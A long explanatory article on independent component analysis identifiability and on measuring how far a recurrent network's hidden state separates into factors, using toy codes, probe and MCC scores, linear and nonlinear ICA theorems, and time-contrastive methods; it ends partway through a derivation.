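# Independent component analysis and the disentangling of recurrent networks' hidden states

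## What does it mean to read one factor off a recurrent network's hidden state?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Anything the network retains about earlier items, such as the position of a moving object or the word three steps back, must be in that vector, but the numbers are unlabelled. Depending on the network, the object's position may be one of those numbers, a weighted sum of many of them, or recoverable only through a complicated calculation.

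Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for a similar problem. For example, several microphones record several speakers at once, each recording is a mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the individual voices from the recordings alone. Identifiability theorems state when this is possible and how much remains undetermined even then. Hidden states also look like mixtures of factors one would like to separate, so the theorems might apply to them too. Whether they explain which hidden states can be separated into factors depends on the theorems' assumptions and on what counts as separation.

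### The hidden state and its gates

At step t the network computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, and f is a function that the network learns in training and then applies unchanged at every step. The entries of hₜ are the activities of the hidden units. A second function, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output. To predict the next symbol, a common readout computes one weighted sum of the hidden units for each possible symbol, then converts the sums into probabilities with a softmax (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014, *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*).

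In the simplest networks, f multiplies the input and the previous state by two matrices, adds the results and passes each entry through a squashing function such as tanh. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) points out that such a unit replaces its content at every step. A value therefore survives only if the network recomputes it correctly each time. Gated networks instead use the input and the hidden state to compute a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its old value a unit keeps. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the new value is an average of the old value and a new candidate, weighted by the gate. The older long short-term memory (LSTM) does something similar in a separate memory cell. Chung and colleagues trained all three kinds with about the same number of parameters. On one set of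 raw speech recordings, the average negative log-probability of the test data (lower is better) was 2.70 for the LSTM, 3.59 for the GRU and 6.44 for the tanh network, but the three were close on polyphonic music.

### What counts as a factor, and when data can fix it

A factor is a variable in the process that generated the data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists several names that different fields use for it: latent variable, factor of variation, feature and concept. In ICA it is called a source. The observations are mixtures of the sources, and the function that turns sources into observations is called the mixing. Linear mixing multiplies the sources s by a matrix A to give the observations, x = As.

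A quantity in a model is identifiable if the distribution of the observations determines it. For parameters, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, require that any two settings that produce the same distribution be the same setting. One of their examples is a program that draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads whenever the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4 both give heads about 69% of the time. Because the model gives both settings the same distribution of tosses, neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can tell them apart.

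The ambiguity is whatever the distribution of the observations leaves undetermined. Linear mixing always leaves the scale and order of the sources ambiguous, because doubling a source and halving its column of A gives the same observations, and so does reordering the sources and columns together. Few people mind that. A theorem that determines the factors only up to an invertible matrix is much weaker, because each recovered quantity may still be a mixture of all the factors. This weaker result is usually called linear identifiability, but a paper that calls its factors "identifiable" may mean either this or the stronger result.

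### Four grades of disentangling

Papers also use "disentangled" in different senses. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, use it for factors that lie in orthogonal directions of the hidden state, whether or not any single unit corresponds to a factor. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, typically require each coordinate to match one factor, apart from order and scale. It is easier to distinguish four grades of disentanglement, which a toy case can illustrate. The toy case has a hidden state with two units and two factors, s₁ and s₂, each equal to −1 or +1, with all four combinations equally common.

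The weakest requirement is that some function, possibly nonlinear, recovers the factors from the hidden state. For example, if h₁ = s₁ and h₂ = s₁s₂, both factors can be recovered, since h₁h₂ = s₂. But no weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ gives s₂, because s₂ has zero correlation with both units.

A factor is linearly readable if one fixed weighted sum of the units, plus a constant, recovers it. For example, if two units h₁ and h₂ mix two factors s₁ and s₂ so that h₁ = s₁ + s₂ and h₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, each unit responds to both factors. Both factors are still linearly readable, because s₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ and s₂ = h₂ − h₁.

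These two readouts have weights (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in nearly opposite directions, and this amplifies noise. If every unit carries independent noise of the same variance, the noise in the estimate of s₁ has five times that variance. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) gives h₁ = s₁ − s₂ and h₂ = s₁ + s₂, so the readouts are s₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and s₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/2. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so this grade is called linear readability in orthogonal directions. The noise in the estimate of s₁ now has half the variance of one unit's noise, a tenth of what it was in the first case, although a change in s₁ moves the hidden state by the same amount in both cases.

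The strictest grade is axis alignment, where each unit responds to at most one factor. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (2, 0) gives h₁ = −s₂ and h₂ = 2s₁. The order, the sign and the scale have changed, but one can now inspect the units singly. (With factors that vary continuously, a unit might respond to one factor along a curve, say to its cube. Joshi and colleagues treat that as a class of its own, and a strictly linear readout would miss part of it.)

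Trained networks differ in how easily their hidden states separate into parts. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tested whether removing one part of the hidden state would damage one task and spare another. They searched for such parts among single units, then after a rotation of the hidden state, then after a more general invertible linear map. For one pair of unrelated tasks, tanh networks scored 0.00, 0.37 and 0.47 on these three searches. Networks with softplus units, whose activity cannot go below zero, already scored 0.59 on single units. Someone who had examined the tanh networks only unit by unit would have concluded that there was nothing to separate. The parts in this study carry whole tasks, which are coarser than factors, but the same mistake is possible with factors.

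### How to measure each grade

The basic tool is the probe, a regression that an analyst fits from the hidden state to a factor while keeping the network's weights frozen. Analysts usually score it by R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the factor. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the factor's mean scores 0. A linear probe tests only whether the factor can be read linearly from the hidden state. It scores 1 on all three matrices above, and Joshi and colleagues note more generally that R² does not distinguish mixed units from aligned ones.

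A probe can also succeed on the combinations of factors it was fitted on and fail on the rest. Take the product code, h₁ = s₁ and h₂ = s₁s₂, and leave out the case where both factors are −1. The weighted sum 1 − h₁ + h₂ equals s₂ in the three remaining cases, but in the missing case it gives 3 instead of −1. A stricter test is to fit the probe on some combinations and score it on others. Vafidis and colleagues did this with recurrent networks that had learned many yes-or-no classifications of a noisy point in the plane. They fitted a linear probe for the point's coordinates on three quadrants and tested it on the fourth. The median R² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a probe fitted on all four, which is good evidence that the same weighted sums work across the whole plane.

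The angle between the two probes' weight vectors, used to measure orthogonality, approached 90 degrees as the number of classifications grew well beyond the number of coordinates. Individual units still responded to both coordinates.

Most networks have far more units than factors, so the angle between two probes depends partly on how the analyst fits them. Suppose a three-unit hidden state is h₁ = s₁, h₂ = s₂ and h₃ = s₁ + s₂. An analyst can read s₁ from the first unit and s₂ from the second, with probes at 90 degrees to each other. The smallest weights that recover s₁ and s₂ are (2, −1, 1)/3 and (−1, 2, 1)/3, which are at 120 degrees. Both pairs of probes recover the factors exactly.

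The standard score for axis alignment is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The analyst correlates every unit with every factor, pairs units with factors one to one so that the absolute correlations are as large as possible, and averages them. A score of 1 means that each factor has a unit of its own. In the toy case all of these scores can be worked out exactly:

| Grade | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | Linear probe R² for s₁ and s₂ | Angle between probes | MCC |
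|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear function only | s₁, s₁s₂ | 1 and 0 | none | 0.50 |
| Linearly readable | s₁ + s₂, s₁ + 2s₂ | 1 and 1 | 162° | 0.80 |
| Readable in orthogonal directions | s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂ | 1 and 1 | 90° | 0.71 |
| Axis-aligned | −s₂, 2s₁ | 1 and 1 | 90° | 1.00 |

The MCC is lower for the orthogonal code than for the skewed one, so values below 1 do not rank hidden states by grade. The MCC also depends on how the factors are correlated in the data. If the two factors correlate at 0.9, the skewed code's MCC rises from 0.80 to 0.98, although its units are as mixed as before. Joshi and colleagues prove that this inflation occurs for linearly mixed codes, and they find that small samples also inflate the score. Pure noise scored an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples. They regard the score as unreliable once the number of units exceeds about a tenth of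 the number of samples, so a network of 1,000 units requires at least 10,000 hidden states.

The distinction between linear recovery and axis alignment matters in practice. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, scored the same trained classifiers on both. Every configuration scored near-perfectly on linear recovery, but only one, with sparse factors and non-negative units, also became axis-aligned.

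### What a good probe score leaves open

A high R² means that a weighted sum of the units predicts the factor on the data at hand, which can happen even when the hidden state doesn't encode the factor itself. If s₁ and s₂ correlate at 0.9 and the hidden state encodes only s₁, a linear probe for s₂ still gets an R² of 0.81. Testing the probe on data where s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated would reveal this.

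The score also does not show that the network uses what the probe finds, because the analyst adds the probe, while the network has its own readout with its own weights. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models during pretraining, separates what a probe can find from what the network's readout expresses. It fits a linear probe to a hidden state and also decodes the same state with readouts from other points in training. A state may encode an answer that the readout at that point in training does not yet express.

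The direction used to read a factor from the hidden state generally differs from the direction that changes only that factor, unless the code is orthogonal. In the skewed code, the probe for s₁ has weights (2, −1). Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the decoded s₁ by 5 but also lowers the decoded s₂ by 3. The direction that changes s₁ alone is (1, 1). In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in language models, using sentences they had labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Most of the features they extracted from the activations responded to only one of these concepts, but altering the best feature for a concept often shifted other concepts too.

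### Reading with labels and reading blind

To fit a probe, an analyst needs the true value of the factor for every hidden state in the training set, so they must already have a list of factors and a way to measure them. ICA addresses the problem of reading factors blind, using the hidden states alone.

The orthogonal code shows how this can work. Its four hidden states are (0, 2), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), the corners of a square rotated 45 degrees. The two units are dependent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. But their sum and difference are statistically independent, and no other pair of directions has that property. An analyst who looks for independent directions can therefore find s₁ and s₂ without labels, but can't determine which is which, or their sign and scale.

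Independent component analysis can fail on the product code, where h₁ = s₁ and h₂ = s₁s₂. These units are already independent of each other, so the analyst would stop at once and report s₁s₂ as a factor. The hidden states have exactly the same distribution as if the units had been s₁ and s₂, so the analyst couldn't detect the mistake from them.

Labels help a lot where they exist. Mueller and colleagues compared linear probes, which are trained on labels, with sparse autoencoders, a blind method that rewrites activations as longer vectors of mostly zeros. The probes recovered the concepts considerably better until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed about 0.9. The main reason to use blind methods is to find factors nobody thought to label.

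### Two ways to use a theorem

An identifiability theorem can bear on a recurrent network in two ways, and they call for different checks.

One way to use an ICA theorem is to treat the network itself as the estimator. The sources are in the world, the network's inputs are mixtures of them, and the theorem guarantees that a network trained in a certain way will recover the sources in its hidden units. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) describes one such method, time-contrastive learning, which cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each data point came from. Because the statistics of the sources differ between segments, the network can do this well only by extracting information about the sources. A theorem used this way describes what networks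 learn, so it needs assumptions about the world, the training objective, and whether training gets close to the best possible solution.

In the other case, the network has finished learning and its hidden state is the data. The mixing is now the whole path from the factors through the inputs into the hidden units, and the analyst does the unmixing. The theorem applies if the factors are independent enough and the path from them to the units is simple enough, regardless of how the network came to have that hidden state. ICA may therefore be able to separate the factors in an ordinary next-word predictor's hidden state even if no theorem about learning covers that network. Training can also make every factor linearly readable while the factors depend on each other so strongly that a blind search for independent directions finds the wrong ones.

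Klindt and colleagues argue that training on classification recovers the factors up to a linear map, and that an analyst can then undo this map without labels if the factors are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. The second step depends on the first. *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025), which models recordings from motor cortex, suggests that the hidden state of a plain low-rank recurrent network may be too entangled after training for any rotation to recover meaningful groups. It proposes building the separation into the network during training.

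## What does linear independent component analysis guarantee?

Blind separation has its strongest guarantee when the mixing is linear. In the model x = As, s is the vector of n sources, and A is here a fixed invertible n × n matrix. The analyst has only samples of x, which may be hidden states, and wants to find an unmixing matrix W such that the entries of y = Wx are the sources.

Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis*, defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components of a vector as nearly independent as possible. Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation, because it means that no component carries any information about the others. Comon also proved that the search succeeds when the sources are mutually independent, none is constant, and at most one is Gaussian (follows the bell curve). Under these conditions, if the entries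 of Wx are independent, each entry is one of the sources times a constant, and every source appears exactly once.

Forré (2026) states the same theorem as a uniqueness result in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. If two analysts each find an invertible matrix and a set of independent sources that together reproduce x, their matrices must have the same columns, apart from order, sign and scale. Neither analyst needs to know what the sources mean or how they are distributed.

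If the factors in a hidden state meet these conditions and mix linearly, an analyst can separate them without labels so that each has its own axis. The network's own units may not line up with those axes. The guarantee depends on linearity because, under a general nonlinear mixing, many different sets of independent variables can produce the same data.

### Whitening leaves a rotation

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the observations x, which contains their variances and covariances. For sources of unit variance, this matrix is AAᵀ. Because it is symmetric, it gives only n(n+1)/2 equations for the n² entries of A. With two sources, there are three equations for four unknowns.

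Whitening, a linear transformation that makes the observations uncorrelated and gives each unit variance, uses all of these equations. Pavan and Miranda (2018) show in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* that the mixing that remains after whitening is an orthogonal matrix, i.e. a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

To whiten the skewed code from the toy case, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, we first divide x₁ by √2 to give it unit variance. The best linear prediction of x₂ from x₁ is 1.5x₁, and subtracting it from x₂ leaves (s₂ − s₁)/2. After rescaling, the whitened pair is (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2. Both are 45 degrees from the sources, but we can't tell this from the covariance matrix, because every rotation of a white pair is also white. With 50 sources, 1,225 angles would remain unknown.

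### Why independence fixes the rotation

The remaining step depends on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published separately in 1953. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables, v₁ = a₁u₁ + … + a_N u_N and v₂ = b₁u₁ + … + b_N u_N, are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian or constant.

Pavan and Miranda outline a proof with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable u is the average of exp(iωu) as a function of ω, and it determines the distribution of u. When independent variables add, their characteristic functions multiply, so the logarithms add. Writing Ψ for such a logarithm, the independence of v₁ and v₂ gives

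Ψ_v₁(ω₁) + Ψ_v₂(ω₂) = Σᵢ Ψ_uᵢ(aᵢω₁ + bᵢω₂).

Every variable that enters both sums contributes a term on the right that involves ω₁ and ω₂ together. The left has no such terms, so these terms must cancel. A lemma of Darmois shows that they can cancel only if the functions Ψ_uᵢ are polynomials. Variables whose two weights have the same ratio need separate treatment. By a theorem of Marcinkiewicz, Ψ is a polynomial only for Gaussian variables and constants.

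Suppose the analyst's outputs are independent, and let M be the orthogonal matrix that maps the sources to them. If a column of M has more than one nonzero entry, the corresponding source contributes to more than one independent output, so it must be Gaussian. An orthogonal matrix cannot have exactly one such column, because if every other column has a single nonzero entry, the last column must too in order to be orthogonal to them. A wrong rotation can therefore give independent outputs only if at least two sources are Gaussian, so the guarantee still holds when only one is.

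Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof for sources with smooth densities, and *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* builds on the same idea. If the outputs are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one-variable functions, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. In terms of the sources, the same matrix is a rotated diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the curvatures of the sources' log densities. A Gaussian's log density is a parabola, so its curvature is the same everywhere. For several Gaussians of equal variance, the diagonal matrix is a multiple of the identity, so rotation leaves it unchanged. If at most one source is Gaussian, all the curvatures differ at some points, and at those points only a reordering or a change of sign keeps the matrix diagonal.

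### Two uniform sources

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them unit variance, and rotate them by an angle θ:

y₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ and y₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

The variances remain 1 and the covariance remains 0 at every angle, so we cannot determine θ from second-order statistics, but we can from excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, excess kurtosis is the average fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 1.8 − 3 = −1.2 for a uniform variable. Forré shows that when the squared weights of a sum add up to 1, the excess kurtosis of the sum is found by multiplying each source's excess kurtosis by the fourth power of its weight and adding the results. For y₁ this gives −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

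| Angle θ | Variance of y₁ | Covariance of y₁ and y₂ | Excess kurtosis of y₁, uniform sources | Excess kurtosis of y₁, Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | 1 | 0 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |

If an analyst turns the axes until the kurtosis of y₁ is farthest from zero, the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees and y₁ is one of the sources, up to sign. For the whitened pair from the skewed code, the kurtosis starts at −0.6, and turning the axes 45 degrees in either direction recovers a source.

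At 45 degrees, the square of possible values stands on a corner, as it did for the orthogonal code. So y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated, but the value of one limits the values the other can take.

Kurtosis is a convenient measure, but the theorem does not depend on it. Forré gives the example of a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise takes one of two opposite values with equal probability. Its excess kurtosis is zero, although the variable is not Gaussian. Two such sources are identifiable, but a search by kurtosis could not separate them because the excess kurtosis of their mixtures is zero in every direction. Comon's own criterion was mutual information, which is zero only when the components are independent. Comon estimated it by an expansion in cumulants, the family of statistics that includes variance and excess kurtosis.

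### When an assumption fails

If two or more sources are Gaussian, the last column of the table applies. No statistic of any order depends on the angle, because the joint distribution is rotationally symmetric. However, Forré shows that the columns of A for the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable. If three of ten sources are Gaussian, the analyst can still recover the other seven, and only the three Gaussian sources remain mixed with one another.

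Nearly Gaussian sources satisfy the theorem, but separating them requires a lot of data. If both sources have an excess kurtosis of −0.05, the kurtosis of the estimated sources differs by 0.025 between the correct rotation angle and the worst one. With N independent samples of nearly Gaussian data, the standard error of a kurtosis estimate is about √(24/N), so reducing it to 0.025 takes almost 40,000 samples.

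Dependence between the sources is a more serious problem. Suppose two factors correlate at 0.9 because the second is partly a consequence of the first, so that s₂ = 0.9s₁ + √0.19 e, where e is independent of s₁ and both are non-Gaussian. Then s₁ and e are independent sources in a valid linear model, and by Comon's theorem ICA will find them. But e correlates with s₂ at only 0.44, whereas a linear probe trained with labels would recover both factors exactly. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a use for this behaviour in causal discovery, where the goal is to find the independent disturbances, but it doesn't help someone looking for s₂.

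Uncorrelated factors can also be impossible to recover. Suppose an object moves around a ring with its angle φ uniformly distributed, and the factors are its two coordinates, cos φ and sin φ. These are uncorrelated and non-Gaussian, but the distribution of positions is the same after any rotation, so no blind method can use it to identify the original axes.

The sources must also be mutually independent. Pavan and Miranda note that pairwise independence of the sources is not enough in general, although pairwise independence of the outputs is enough once the sources are mutually independent. Suppose, as in the product code, that a hidden state is an invertible linear mixture of s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1. Any two of these three variables are independent, and all three have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. A search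 by kurtosis returns all three, but each is the product of the other two, so nothing in the hidden states distinguishes the original pair.

*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) describes independent subspace analysis, a weaker model that keeps some of the guarantee. The sources form groups that are independent of each other, but sources within a group may depend on each other in any way. An analyst could then separate the plane that holds the ring from the rest of the hidden state, but the axes within that plane would remain arbitrary.

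When the observations contain noise, so that x = As + n, knowing A is no longer enough to recover the sources. Applying the inverse of A yields s plus the transformed noise, which the inverse may amplify, as it does in the skewed code. Ordinary whitening is also slightly wrong because the covariance matrix of x now includes that of the noise, so the mixing that remains after whitening is generally not a pure rotation.

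Davies (2004), in *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA*, showed that the mixing remains identifiable under noise, but the noise covariance is only partly identifiable, because one can count some Gaussian noise either as noise or as part of a source. For example, a source that is ±1 plus a Gaussian term, observed without noise, gives the same data as a ±1 source observed through Gaussian noise. Forré proves that if no source contains such a Gaussian part, and the columns of A are linearly independent, then the data determine A, the source distributions and the noise covariance, up to order, scale and constant shifts. Any source with a bounded range meets the first condition. The result holds even if the noise is correlated across observations.

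### Separation through time

Comon's theorem uses only the distribution of x at a single moment, so it would still apply if the recording's time steps were shuffled. Forré notes that dependence between successive values of a source does not change what the method finds, provided that averages over time still converge to the true averages, though the dependence may slow that convergence.

Dependence over time can also make the sources identifiable, in place of non-Gaussianity. If the sources are uncorrelated with each other at every delay, the covariance between x(t) and x(t − τ) is AD(τ)Aᵀ, where D(τ) is a diagonal matrix of the sources' autocorrelations (each source's correlation with its own value τ steps earlier). After whitening, A becomes an orthogonal matrix Q, and the covariance is QD(τ)Qᵀ. This is an eigenvalue decomposition, so the columns of Q are the eigenvectors, which are unique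 up to order and sign if the autocorrelations all differ.

If two Gaussian sources with autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.5 at a delay of one step are rotated by 45 degrees, the rotated pair is indistinguishable from the sources at any single moment. But the rotated pair's covariance matrix between one step and the next has 0.7 in both diagonal entries and −0.2 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, and its eigenvectors point along the original sources. If both autocorrelations were 0.9, the matrix would be 0.9 times the identity at every rotation angle, so the covariance at this delay could not be used to find the sources.

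Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this approach to Tong and colleagues (1991), whose AMUSE algorithm uses a single delay, and Belouchrani and colleagues (1997), whose SOBI algorithm searches for the one rotation that comes closest to diagonalizing the matrices for several delays at once. SOBI can separate two sources with the same autocorrelation at one delay, as long as their autocorrelations differ at another delay it uses. If the variances of the sources change at different times, covariance matrices from different stretches of the recording can also be used in place of the delayed ones.

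All these approaches still require that the sources not depend on each other, and the time-based ones require this across delays too. Memory can violate the requirement across delays. Suppose a hidden state holds the current input u(t) and the previous input u(t − 1), and the inputs are independent from step to step. The two factors are independent at any one moment, so Comon's theorem applies if u is non-Gaussian. But the previous input at one step is the current input of the step before, so the two factors are perfectly correlated across a delay of one step.

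Usual implementations of AMUSE average the delayed covariance matrix with its transpose before computing eigenvectors. Here that would return the sum and the difference of the two inputs. The eigenvalues would be 0.5 and −0.5, far enough apart to suggest a clean separation. The analyst could catch the mistake by checking whether the matrix is symmetric before averaging, as it should be under the model.

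### More sources than observations

So far A has been square. If there are more observed variables than sources and no noise, the data lie in a subspace, and an analyst can remove the empty directions with principal component analysis and proceed as before. If there are fewer observed variables than sources, as in a network with fewer units than factors, A has no inverse.

Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen extended Comon's result to this case in 2004. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and no two columns of A are parallel, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns, however many sources there are. Eriksson and Koivunen distinguished between identifying A and separating the sources, two goals that coincide when A is invertible. Eriksson's *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation* (2004) adds a third concept,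 "uniqueness", which concerns the distributions of the sources.

The condition on parallel columns is unavoidable. If two sources enter the observations along the same direction, only a weighted sum of them appears, and a single source could replace the pair. When no columns are parallel, Forré uses an extension of the Darmois–Skitovich argument to compare two models of the same data. Any column of one model that is not parallel to a column of the other must belong to a Gaussian source. So if all the sources are non-Gaussian, the two models must have the same columns up to scaling. Forré also recovers the sources' distributions, up to some Gaussian noise, but only when the columns of A are linearly independent, which is impossible with more sources than observations.

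Knowing A perfectly does not guarantee that the sources can be read out linearly. Let x₁ = s₁ + 2s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + 2s₃, with independent, unit-variance sources. The columns of A are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), so no two are parallel. A linear readout w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ equals w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + 2(w₁ + w₂)s₃. Reading s₁ alone requires w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, so w₁ is also 0 and the readout is always zero. The best linear readouts reach an R² of 0.56 for s₁, 0.56 for s₂ and 0.89 for s₃.

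These three values add up to 2, the number of observations. For uncorrelated sources and noiseless linear mixing, the R² values of the best linear readouts always add up to the number of linearly independent observations. With k sources and p observations, the average R² is therefore at most p/k. The mixing matrix can change how the total is divided among the sources, but it can't raise the total above p.

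A nonlinear readout can sometimes do better than a linear one. If the three sources are all −1 or +1, the sign of x₁ is s₃, and subtracting 2s₃ from each observation gives s₁ and s₂ exactly. If the sources can take any value, no function of x can recover them, because raising s₁ and s₂ by 2 and lowering s₃ by 1 leaves both observations unchanged. A nonlinear readout also works when the sources are so sparse that only one is active at a time. The vector x is then a multiple of one column of A, and the column and the multiple give the active source and its size. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that dictionary learning, which looks for such sparse descriptions, is essentially ICA with noise and more components than observations. The dictionary rebuilds the observations from the sources linearly, but recovering the sources from the observations requires a nonlinear function.

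## What is lost when the mixing is nonlinear, and what does time restore?

The guarantee for linear mixing does not hold for general functions. In nonlinear ICA the model is x = f(s), where the sources s are again independent but f may be any smooth, invertible function. An analyst can still search for a function of x whose outputs are independent, but such functions exist for almost any data, and most of them mix the sources. This problem applies to hidden states because a factor in the world usually passes through several nonlinear steps before it affects a hidden unit.

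### Independent outputs from any data

Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if nothing limits the mixing function, the problem always has infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct them. The idea goes back to work by Darmois in the 1950s, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues. For two observed variables it takes two steps:

y₁ = F(x₁) and y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁).

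Here F(x₁) is the probability that the first variable is at most x₁, and F(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the second is at most x₂ among cases with the same x₁. So y₁ ranks x₁ against all the data, and y₂ ranks x₂ against only the cases that share its x₁. Both ranks are uniform between 0 and 1. Because y₂ has this same distribution for every value of x₁, it is independent of x₁ and therefore of y₁. A third variable would be ranked among the cases that share the first two, and so on.

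This procedure does not use the sources. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, if independence were enough to identify a source, the first observed variable would always be a source, up to a change of scale, which is absurd. An analyst who started with x₂ would conclude the same about x₂.

The skewed code from the toy case, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂, shows how badly the outputs can mix the sources. Let the sources be uniform between −1 and 1. Whenever s₁ + s₂ is positive, the recipe gives

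y₁ = 1 − (2 − s₁ − s₂)²/8 and y₂ = (1 − s₁)/(2 − s₁ − s₂).

At s₁ = s₂ = 0.5 the outputs are 0.88 and 0.50. If s₂ alone drops to 0, they become 0.72 and 0.33. Both outputs depend on both sources, yet the outputs are exactly independent of each other. Because the mixing in this example is linear, linear ICA would have recovered both sources from the same data. Comon's theorem works because the search covers only matrices. If any unmixing function is allowed, independence is not enough to identify the sources.

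There are many more solutions, because an analyst can turn y₁ and y₂ into Gaussian variables, one at a time, and then rotate the pair by any angle, and the two remain independent. Assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because a suitable one-dimensional function can give each output any distribution.

### The same problem in deep learning

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) gave the result a modern form in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They prove that for any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one functions leave the joint distribution unchanged even though every output depends on every input almost everywhere. One way to build such a function is to turn each variable into a Gaussian, rotate them all together, and turn each one back.

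Suppose a program draws images from the original variables. A second program can first undo one of these functions and then draw, and its images will have the same distribution. No method can determine from the images alone which program made them, and a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other.

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data and real networks may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives. They tested whether common methods benefit from this structure, using variational autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses an observation into a few latent numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the observation from them. They trained six variants, each with a penalty meant to encourage disentangled latents, on seven image datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 models. The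 choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

So two runs that differ only in their seed can differ considerably in disentanglement. This would be expected if training picks among equally good solutions, although the experiment does not separate that from ordinary failures of optimization. The researchers also found no way to identify the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar scores showed no clear relation to disentanglement. By the same disentanglement measure, the best settings from one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another dataset only 59.3% of the time.

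### Why time helps

One response is to restrict the mixing. For example, the sources can still be identifiable if f is a matrix followed by a separate one-dimensional distortion of each observed variable, but few real processes are that simple. A more productive response has been to use structure in the data that the ranking recipe does not use.

The recipe treats every moment as a separate draw from the same distribution. Suppose instead that each source depends on its own past and that the sources are independent of each other at every delay. In the example above, y₁ now and y₂ one step ago each depend on both sources, so they will generally be dependent, even though y₁ and y₂ at the same moment are not. Requiring independence across delays as well rules out false solutions of this kind.

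*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) credits Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) with what is probably the first proof of this kind for general nonlinear mixing. The proof requires every source to have a different autocorrelation function, much as linear methods based on delayed covariances do. Two speakers with similar voices might not meet that condition.

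### Permutation-contrastive learning

In *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017) removed the need for the sources to have different autocorrelations. Their method, permutation-contrastive learning, trains a network on an artificial classification task. The observations are x(t) = f(s(t)), where s(t) is the vector of sources and f is smooth and invertible. Each source depends on its own past but not on the other sources, and its statistics stay the same over time.

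The training data are pairs of observations. Real pairs place each observation beside the one before it, (x(t), x(t−1)). Shuffled pairs place it beside an observation from a random time, (x(t), x(t*)). From each observation the network computes n features, h₁ to hₙ, one for each source it is supposed to find. It then gives the pair a score,

r = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x(t)), hᵢ(x(t−1))),

where the functions ψᵢ are also learned. A logistic function turns the score into a probability that the pair is real. The restriction in this formula matters a great deal: the network compares each feature with its own past value and never with the past of another feature.

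With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is the logarithm of how much likelier the pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. The mixing function drops out of this ratio, because it stretches or squeezes both densities by the same factor. Since the sources are independent, what remains is one term per source:

r = Σᵢ [log p(sᵢ(t), sᵢ(t−1)) − log p(sᵢ(t)) − log p(sᵢ(t−1))].

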